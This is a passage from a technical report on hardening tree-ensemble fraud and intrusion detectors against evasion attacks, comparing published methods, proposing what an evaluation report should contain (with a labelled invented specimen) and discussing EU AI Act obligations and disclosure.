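*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compares these methods on 10,000 rows of the IEEE-CIS payment data, sampled so that fraud was much more common than in the original. The figures are medians. Robust Boost is a boosting method that includes robustness in its training objective.

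| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s |
| GROOT forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s |
| Hongge Chen's method, forest | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s |
| Hongge Chen's method, boosted trees | 74% | 41% | 3.1 s |
| Robust Boost | 78% | 78% | 47 min |
| Treant | Unfinished | Unfinished | Over the limit |

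Treant could not complete training, tuning and verification within the 48-hour limit. On three datasets with at most 1,000 rows, it took 9 to 48 minutes to train, while GROOT took less than a second.

GROOT appeared to give nearly complete protection with no drawback against an attacker who could change each feature by at most 0.00015. For a feature that ran from 0 to 10,000 before it was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that is a change of 1.5. The ordinary models must have had splits extremely close to many payments, and robust training moved those splits away. Moving them is worthwhile, but the result is little evidence of how well GROOT would work against a fraudster who can halve the amount. The 0.00015 limit was meant to let the attacker defeat about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct answers, but the forest in the table lost 87% of them, and the study does not explain the difference.

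The study gives no false-positive or detection rates. A model can look robust by mostly predicting the larger class, according to the study, because a model that always gives the same answer cannot be evaded. Forests trained for robustness with GROOT or Hongge Chen's method still took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train.

### Retraining on attacked examples

Adversarial retraining, Feedzai's approach, changes the training data but not the splitting rule. Kantchelian and colleagues did this while boosting their digit classifier. Before adding each tree, they altered all 11,876 training images to fool the trees built so far, changing up to 28 of the 784 pixels in each image. The next tree then learned from the original and altered images together. They ran this for 1,000 rounds and had to increase tree depth from 4 to 6 to keep the error rate acceptable.

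The final model's error rate was 0.20%, slightly lower than the original's 0.25%. It was the most robust model in the comparison against L0 attacks, which change as few pixels as possible, but it was easier to evade than the original under L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. The training had included only attacks that changed a few pixels by any amount, and the model became more sensitive to small changes spread over many pixels. The equivalent mistake with a fraud detector would be to train it against large changes in the transaction amount and leave it open to small changes in everything else.

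In July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarey published a similar experiment with Square Attack. They altered some of the training examples by up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, added one altered example for every four originals, and retrained each model once. The gains below are in accuracy under Square Attack, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3.

| Data | Model | Before | Change after retraining |
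|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links | XGBoost | 0.372 | +0.383 |
| Phishing links | Random forest | 0.769 | −0.049 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | About 0.30 | +0.075 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.184 | +0.156 |

For the three models where the effect on unaltered inputs is clear, hardening lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. On UNSW-NB15, XGBoost also improved against ZOO and HopSkipJump, so its gains were not specific to Square Attack. The random forest improved too, but at the largest budget it still classified only 7% of flows correctly. Rajhans and Khawarey think the random forest for phishing detection got worse because the altered examples were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust.

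The figures combine missed attacks with false alarms, as they do throughout the study. Square Attack ignored the rules for valid records, so the models partly learned to resist inputs that no attacker could send.

Whether such training helps against realistic attacks varies by domain. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) hardened some models with realistic examples and others with the same number of unrealistic ones, then ran realistic attacks on both. Unrealistic examples protected the model for botnet traffic. They helped only a little for text, and they did not help for malware, however many the researchers added.

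The difference seems to depend on where the altered examples end up. In the botnet test, the unrealistic attack moved examples in much the same direction as the realistic one, and about as far relative to the distance to the other class. In the malware test, it moved them in different directions and not nearly as far.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also measured how long the attacks take. Generating 10,000 realistic malware examples would take more than five days, at 45.3 seconds each, while the same number of unrealistic ones would take 20 seconds, at 0.002 seconds each. For botnet traffic, a realistic example took 0.95 seconds and an unrealistic one 0.12 seconds, so 10,000 realistic examples would take under three hours. Network defenders therefore have little reason to train on impossible flows once someone has specified the rules that real flows must follow.

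### Monotone constraints

A defender can rule out some evasions by imposing a monotone constraint, which ensures that raising a chosen feature never lowers the score, whatever the values of the other features. This is useful where an attacker can easily add things but can't remove them. For example, a malware author can include extra libraries in a program but can't remove the ones it needs, and an intruder can send extra packets but must still send those that carry out the attack.

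Incer, Theodorides and colleagues applied the idea to malware in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). According to Chen and colleagues, the method assumes that attackers find certain features much harder to decrease than to increase, and it prevents them from evading the detector by increasing those features.

To enforce a monotone constraint in a tree ensemble, the training algorithm rejects any split on the chosen feature that would give a lower output to the side with higher feature values. It also limits the outputs further down the tree so that later splits can't reverse the order. If no tree's output falls as the feature rises, the sum of the outputs can't fall either, so the defender doesn't need a solver to prove that the ensemble is monotone in that feature. XGBoost and LightGBM both offer monotone constraints as a setting.

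The three-tree detector breaks such a constraint on the amount. Suppose it raises an alarm at a score of 5 or more. A payment of 250, the fifth in an hour from a 10-day-old account, scores 6 and raises an alarm. If the fraudster increases the amount to 300, tree 3's output drops from 2 to 0, the score falls to 4 and the larger payment passes.

A monotone constraint would forbid that drop. If training gave both of tree 3's leaves for young accounts an output of 1, the two payments would each score 5 and raise an alarm. But the detector would also flag every legitimate payment of 300 or more from a young account that had already made several payments in the hour. Before the change, those payments scored 4 and passed.

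The constraint can cause many more false alarms where malicious activity involves low values. Many port scans, for example, consist of very short connections. If a detector's score can't fall as the number of packets rises, a detector that flags a two-packet scan must also flag every longer flow that is otherwise identical. It will either raise many false alarms or miss the scan. The constraint also doesn't protect against an attacker who lowers the feature. In the ratings by Chen and colleagues, 20 of the 25 Twitter features cost almost nothing to increase and more to decrease, so those features would be natural candidates for the constraint.

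### Detecting evasion as it happens

A defender can check each input for signs of tampering without changing the model. One approach is to examine which leaf the input reaches in each tree. An input altered to evade the detector often crosses just enough splits to get past it, so it can reach a combination of leaves that ordinary inputs rarely produce.

OC-Score, which Devos, Perini and others introduced in 2023, stores the leaf lists of correctly classified training examples. For a new input, it finds the most similar stored list and counts the trees in which the two differ. If ordinary payments typically differ in 5 of 250 trees and a new one differs in 40, the new one is suspicious.

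This depends on the evasion being unusual. The payments that evade the three-tree detector at a threshold of 0 are small, slow ones from older accounts. They reach the same leaves as most legitimate payments, so the count of differences would be 0.

OC-Score is slow because it compares each input with every stored leaf list. Maverick, the system Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani present in *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), replaces this search with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. They train it on the stored lists, so it reproduces familiar combinations of leaves well and unfamiliar ones badly. They report the same detection accuracy as OC-Score at 85 to 563 times the speed. They also prove that their measure of reproduction error ranks inputs as OC-Score does, but the proof assumes that the nearest stored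 list is known. Whether the autoencoder's output is close enough to that list has to be tested.

*Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2024) presents Iceman, which uses regions of the feature space instead of leaf lists. Before deployment, a verification tool finds every region around the correctly classified examples, within the attacker's budget, where the model's answer would change. Verification normally stops at the first such region, but Iceman stores them all. If a new input falls in or near one of these regions, Iceman reverses the model's answer. A flow the model classified as harmless becomes a high-priority alert, and one it classified as an attack becomes a probable false alarm.

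Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani compared Iceman with OC-Score and GROOT on two network datasets and on traffic from inside two cars. Half the inputs were altered. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate.

| Data | GROOT | OC-Score | Iceman |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA-DDoS | 100%, 0% | 100%, 67% | 100%, 0% |
| CIC-IoT-2023 | 83%, 11% | 97%, 3% | 99%, 4% |
| Hyundai | 75%, 0% | 96%, 0% | 100%, 2% |
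| Ford | 94%, 89% | 50%, 26% | 100%, 0% |

On the Ford data, GROOT flagged 89% of harmless inputs. More of the attacks than of the harmless messages lay near the model's decision boundary, and Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani believe GROOT expanded the region it treats as malicious to cover them. The same thing happens to the payment of 60 in the six-point example.

Iceman has the best results in the table, but the test conditions were favourable. The attacks changed each feature by at most 0.0001 to 0.005 of its range, and Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tuned the thresholds of Iceman and OC-Score to perform best in these experiments. They also aimed the attacks at the unprotected model. An attacker who knew about Iceman could look for evasions outside its stored regions, for example by making larger changes.

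The false-positive rates are also rounded too coarsely for a busy network. With a million harmless flows a day, a 4% rate would produce 40,000 false alarms. A rate that rounds to 0% could still produce almost 5,000, about ten times as many as a team of ten could investigate.

### Comparing the methods

The studies used different data and attacks, so readers can't rank the methods by comparing the rows below. An arrow shows the change from an ordinary model to a hardened one.

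| Method and test | Protection | Accuracy without attack | False-positive rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based splits, limits up to 0.08, Twitter spam | Evasion costs 9.9 times as much | 99.4% → 98.2% | 0.9% → 2.1% | Not reported |
| Treant, credit-card defaults | AUC of 0.744 under attack | Slightly lower | Not reported | Not reported, but slow in the 2025 comparison |
| GROOT, IEEE-CIS | Accuracy under attack 10% → 76% | 77% → 77% | Not reported, but 0% to 89% in the Iceman tests | 0.3 s → 2.5 s |
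| Adversarial boosting, digits | Better under L0, worse under L1, L2 and L∞ | 99.75% → 99.80% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Square Attack retraining, XGBoost on phishing links | Average accuracy under attack 0.372 → 0.755 | 0.1 points lower | Not reported | Not reported |
| Monotone constraints | Complete against increases in the chosen features | Depends on the data | Depends on the data | Depends on the software |
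| Iceman, four datasets | Detection of 99% to 100% | Model unchanged | 0% to 4% | 33 to 155 min to find the regions |

A defender deciding whether to harden a model should first set the ordinary and hardened models to the same false-positive rate. The Twitter results allow a rough comparison at 1%. Let q be the share of spam that would evade the ordinary model but not the hardened one. The ordinary model then detects 99.74% × (1 − q) of all spam. The hardened model with limits up to 0.08 detects 96.12%, which is more than the ordinary model if q is above 3.6%. The model with limits up to 0.12 detects only 79.49%, so q would have to exceed 20.3% for it to detect more than the ordinary model.

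The calculation favors hardening because it assumes the hardened model still resists evasion after the defender raises its threshold to reach 1%. Even so, the model with the 10.6-fold increase is worth using only if spammers would otherwise get more than a fifth of their spam through by adapting.

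## What should an evaluation report cover?

Several of the hardening studies left out the false-positive rate, the training time or both, so a defender can't use them to choose a method. An evaluation report should include both figures, along with how the tester tested the detector, what they found and when the findings stop applying. It should have enough detail for a manager to decide whether to deploy the detector and for another tester to repeat the work.

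### The decision and the data

The report should first describe what happens after an alarm, since that determines how much harm a false alarm does. It should then give the operating point and the number of alarms the staff can handle in a day. Without this information, a detector can look robust only because the tester set the threshold too low for real use.

The reader needs to know where the data came from, which dates they cover, how many events were malicious, who labelled them and which rows the tester removed. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. The most common was sampling bias, where the data don't represent what the detector will process in use. It affected 90% of the papers at least partly.

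An experiment on Android malware shows how much the source of the data can affect a detector's results. When the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, a detector called Drebin caught 96.4% of the malware. When all the apps came from Google's store, it caught only 84.6%, although its accuracy barely changed (99.4% and 98.0%). In the first test, one of the strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the model had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

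Arp and colleagues also warn against removing rows with uncertain labels from the test data. A deployed detector has to score those cases too, and leaving them out makes the test too easy.

The test data should come from a later period than the data used to train the model and set the threshold. Otherwise the model learns from information that nobody would have had at the time. This is a form of data snooping, which affected 73% of the papers. For fraud, the tester should also wait for customers' complaints before labelling the most recent payments, or unreported fraud will count as legitimate.

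### The attacker and the search

The report should include a table that lists every feature, whether the attacker can change it, in which direction, how much money or effort the change takes, and which other features must change with it. This prevents the evaluation from counting evasions that no attacker could carry out, and from treating a feature as fixed when an attacker could change it by buying another account.

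Readers may disagree with the tester's choices, so the table has to be complete. Zaro lists all 42 changeable flow features by name and notes that some, such as bytes per second, depend partly on the server's replies. Anyone who thinks this gives the attacker too much control can repeat the test with a shorter list.

For each attack, the tester should record what information was available to the attacker, how many queries the attack used and how its strength was checked. The checks could include a random control, a longer run and a comparison with exact search. Without them, a reader can't tell whether an attack failed because the detector was strong or because the attack was weak, as happened with the ZOO attack on boosted trees.

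The count of feasible evasions should come with the rules for a valid input, and the tester should say whether the attack followed them during the search or only had its results filtered afterwards. Zeng and colleagues recommend giving five figures together:

- PR-AUC without an attack
- PR-AUC under attack
- the share of altered records that are valid
- the number of valid records whose classification changed
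- the share of changed classifications that came from valid records

The last figure is misleading without the number of classifications the attack changed. In the strictest test on IEEE-CIS, the figure was 100%, but the attack changed only about four classifications.

If the tester uses exact search, the report should give the certified detection rate, the number of undecided inputs and the time limit. Otherwise a reader may assume that every input without a known evasion is safe.

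### What the results should include

The tester should measure false alarms three times: on the legitimate data used to set the threshold, on later legitimate data, and on legitimate events that an attacker has tried to make look suspicious. The second measurement is needed to detect drift, and the third to detect whether an attacker can deliberately cause false alarms.

The results table should also have a row for each attack type, with a column showing how well the detector catches that type when it is left out of the training data. An overall average can hide a type that the detector nearly always misses. The extra work is small, since Zaro's main experiment, which covered five seeds and every held-out family, took 76 minutes on one graphics processor.

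For payment fraud, the results should include the money lost, because a detector that misses many small frauds may cost less than one that misses a few large ones. For intrusions, where losses are harder to estimate, the number of missed cases is a reasonable substitute.

The tester should retrain the model with several random seeds and report the result for each. In Zaro's tests, when the training data contained no botnet traffic, the neural network FT-Transformer detected 88.2% of that traffic with one seed and none with the other four. Reporting only the average, 17.6%, would have hidden this variation.

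The report should end by stating the evaluation's limits and the changes that would require a new test. Retraining, a new threshold or a new feature can each invalidate a proof of resistance. A change outside the bank, such as a fall in the price of stolen accounts, can do the same.

### A specimen report

The bank, the detector and all the figures in this specimen are invented.

**Card-fraud detector, version 7**

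| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | An alarm holds the payment until an analyst checks it |
| Operating point | Alarm at a fraud probability of 31% or more; analysts can check 500 alarms a day |
| Data | Training on January to May, threshold from June, test on 1 to 28 July, labels from October |
| Test payments | 10,000,000, of which 10,000 are fraudulent |
| Detection without evasion | 8,000 of 10,000 frauds (80%) |
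| False alarms in June | 2,000 of 4,000,000 legitimate payments (0.05%) |
| False alarms in July | 5,994 of 9,990,000 legitimate payments (0.06%) |
| All alarms in July | 8,000 + 5,994 = 13,994, or about 500 a day, of which 57% are true |
| Provoked false alarms | 240 of 10,000 legitimate payments (2.4%), each following three £1 payments by an attacker on the same card |

The fraudster's options are:

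| Feature | Can the fraudster change it? | Direction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Yes | Up or down | A smaller amount steals less |
| Payments in the past hour | Yes, through timing | Up or down | Waiting gives the owner time to block the card |
| Device | Yes | Any | £5 |
| Card's 30-day average | Only by making more payments | Up or down | The price of those payments |
| Age of account | Only by switching cards | Up or down | £20 per card |
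| Recent frauds at the shop | No | None | Not applicable |

The tester attacked a random sample of 1,000 frauds from July. The detector flagged 800 of them without an attack. Every attack recalculated the averages and counts before scoring each payment.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Limit per payment | Feasible evasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | None | 1 attempt | 31 |
| Half the amount, slower payments | None | 1 attempt | 60 |
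| Tree-aware search | Full | 6,000 queries | 214 |
| Exact search | Full | 60 seconds | 230 |

Exact search found every evasion that the other attacks found. Its results by type of fraud, with held-out detection averaged over five seeds, are:

| Type | Tested | Flagged | Evaded | Certified | Undecided | Certified detection rate | Detection when held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, stolen card details | 600 | 480 | 168 | 286 | 26 | 47.7% | 31% |
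| In shops, stolen card | 250 | 215 | 24 | 185 | 6 | 74.0% | 62% |
| Account takeover | 150 | 105 | 38 | 59 | 8 | 39.3% | 22% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **800** | **230** | **530** | **40** | **53.0%** | |

**Loss over four weeks.** Without evasion, the bank loses 2,000 × £150 = £300,000. Each fraud in the sample represents ten in July, so if every fraudster knew the model fully, another 2,300 frauds would pass. At an average of £90 each after alteration, they would add £207,000, for a total of £507,000. If all the undecided cases also passed, they would add 400 × £90 = £36,000, raising the total to £543,000.

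An evaluation report should cover how much results vary between seeds. Across five seeds, the certified detection rate ranged from 49% to 56%, and the detection rate for account takeover, when it was held out, ranged from 9% to 41%.

**Limits.** Sample size alone makes the certified detection rate uncertain by about three percentage points. The test treats each fraud separately and doesn't follow a fraudster over several payments. The bank must repeat the test after retraining the model, changing the threshold or adding a feature, or if false alarms exceed 0.08%.

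### Which figures a manager needs

The invented bank could truthfully announce that its detector withstood 71% of attacks, because the tester found no evasion for 570 of the 800 flagged frauds. A manager would probably conclude that the detector stops 71% of fraud even when criminals adapt. The specimen supports only 53% to 57%, because the 71% figure excludes the 200 frauds that the detector misses without any attack and includes the 40 undecided cases as successes.

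If the bank used only the attack that halves amounts and slows payments, it could claim that the same detector withstood 92.5% of attacks (740 of 800).

The manager needs three results:

- **Detection at the threshold in use:** 80% without evasion, and at least 53% against a fraudster with full knowledge.
- **Workload:** about 500 alarms a day, of which 43% are false. This already uses the analysts' full capacity, so any further drift will leave some alarms unchecked.
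- **Loss over four weeks:** £300,000 without evasion and up to £543,000 with it.

The worst case is unlikely, because few fraudsters would know every split. If all fraudsters halved their amounts and slowed down, 600 more frauds would pass at about £75 each, bringing the total loss to £345,000. A manager deciding whether to pay for hardening should compare its cost with both this loss and the worst case.

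For an intrusion detector, the third result could be the number of missed intrusions, together with the lowest detection rate for a held-out family.

### How published guidance compares

Arp and colleagues cover the data and the operating point well. They recommend precision and recall for rare events, and suggest measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate the operator could tolerate. They also ask evaluators to describe the attacker precisely, and to assume that the attacker knows the system and targets it specifically.

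Two checks from their list of ten mistakes belong in the report. The tester should compare the detector with a simple baseline, such as a short set of fixed rules, because a complicated model that barely beats the rules may not be worth defending. The tester should also check which features drive the decisions, since a model that relies on an accident of the data may fail without any attack. The list doesn't cover the cost of changing each feature, proofs of resistance, false alarms provoked by attackers, or financial loss.

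Papers also often leave out their own limits. The papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed discussed only 22% of the problems identified in them. Of the 49 authors who answered their survey, 92% agreed that security papers often rely on laboratory tests alone.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. It classifies them by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which they occur. In its terms, the strongest attack in the specimen is a white-box integrity violation at deployment. An attacker who knows the features but not the trained model is a "gray-box" attacker, and an experienced intruder could realistically have about that much knowledge.

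The taxonomy helps testers describe attacks consistently. Vassilev and colleagues warn that results from different papers are routinely impossible to compare because the field lacks reliable benchmarks. They recommend measuring accuracy and robustness together, since a defence that improves one and worsens the other is not clearly better. They also want people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

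However, the taxonomy is voluntary and isn't a template for a report. It doesn't set a false-positive rate and, by design, doesn't recommend how much risk to accept. The attacks it lists on the availability of predictive systems include corrupting the training data and sending inputs that waste computing time, but not flooding analysts with false alarms.

A tester could describe the attacker in NIST's terms and check the data and measurements against the list by Arp and colleagues. The tester would still need knowledge of the particular bank or network to produce the table of costs and the loss estimate.

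### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy metrics and results in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoning and against inputs designed to make the model err, including evasion attacks. For systems that keep learning in use, they must limit the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs.

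The article sets no minimum detection rate or attack strength and no maximum false-positive rate, and it doesn't require proofs or held-out tests. A provider could meet its wording with many evaluations, some much weaker than the specimen. The Act's rules on technical documentation require test procedures, measures and signed test reports, but they don't specify the attacks either.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It left Article 15 unchanged but added another way to meet that article's cybersecurity requirements. The law treats a high-risk system as meeting them if the system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets the relevant conditions there.

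The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, Article 15 is therefore law but does not yet bind providers of those systems.

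A detector used only for card fraud will generally not be high-risk. Annex III doesn't list payment monitoring, and its entry on creditworthiness makes an exception for systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". It is less clear whether the exception applies when a bank uses the same score for another decision. Glacis' *Annex III Classification*, a vendor's guide, describes fraud scores that feed into lending decisions and models that combine signs of fraud with creditworthiness as gray areas.

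The law firm William Fry points out, however, that the entry on life and health insurance has no exception for fraud. A system that assesses risk or sets prices for such insurance remains high-risk even if it also detects fraud, unless the fraud detection is really a separate system with its own purpose.

These boundaries could become clearer soon. In May, the European Commission published its non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission scheduled the final version for the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's newsletter *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

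Most intrusion detectors also seem to fall outside the high-risk class. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but a recital to the Act excludes components used only for cybersecurity. An operator whose detector can also shut down physical equipment should get legal advice before relying on that exclusion.

A bank whose detector is outside the high-risk class still has other duties. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, for example, requires banks to test their computer systems regularly. Even where Article 15 isn't binding, it is a useful guide to what a report should cover because it explicitly mentions evasion and poisoning.

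### How much to publish

A complete report would help a fraudster. The specimen gives the threshold, and it shows that account takeover has the lowest certified detection rate and that 500 alarms a day fill the analysts' queue. A list of successful evasions would help even more, because the fraudster would have working examples instead of having to guess.

The usual argument for openness is Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Arp and colleagues cite it as a reason to test with full knowledge of the model, which a bank can do without giving attackers the model. The principle allows a system to keep a secret key that its owner can easily replace. A detector's splits and threshold are only partly like such a key, because retraining may leave the same weaknesses in place.

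In simulated attacks on Italian bank transfers, only full knowledge of the model gave the attacker a consistent advantage. Publishing the general method therefore seems much less dangerous than publishing the trees, the exact threshold or rows that evade the detector, though one set of simulations can't show that partial knowledge is always harmless.

Secrecy has costs too. Customers, regulators and other banks can't judge a claim like "withstood 71% of attacks" without the method and the denominator, and a bank that publishes nothing can hide a weak test even from itself. The best solution is a full internal report and a shorter public one:

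| Content | Internal version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and type of model | Full | Full |
| Data | Sources, dates, cleaning and counts | Period, approximate size and whether the test data were later |
| Operating point | Exact threshold and daily capacity | False-positive rate, rounded |
| Features | Every feature, with direction and cost | Broad groups, and which of them the attacker could change |
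| Attacks | Settings, code and every evading row | Methods, knowledge, query limits and strength checks |
| Results | Every type of attack and seed | Overall detection with and without an attack, undecided share and range across seeds |
| Weak points | Full, with plans to fix them | Only after a fix, or in general terms |
| Limits | Full | Full, except details that reveal a current weakness |

The public version has to use the same definitions and denominators as the internal one. In the specimen, it could give a false-positive rate of 0.06%, detection of 80% without an attack, and a certified rate of 53% with 4% undecided. It could leave out the account-takeover figure while the bank works on it, but should say that results vary widely by type of fraud. An auditor or regulator who has both versions could confirm that they agree.

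The EU's amended rules for high-risk systems make a similar distinction. Technical documentation must give national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance the information they need. The provider must include accuracy figures in the instructions for users, but doesn't have to publish the full documentation.

Researchers who test models trained on public data can usually publish much more, because nobody relies on those models. Zaro released the logs and per-seed results along with the code, so others can check every average. A vendor that sells one detector to many customers should be more careful, since an evasion that works against one customer may work against all. The vendor should also assume that an attacker can buy the product, so keeping the report secret does not remove the need to fix the detector's weaknesses.
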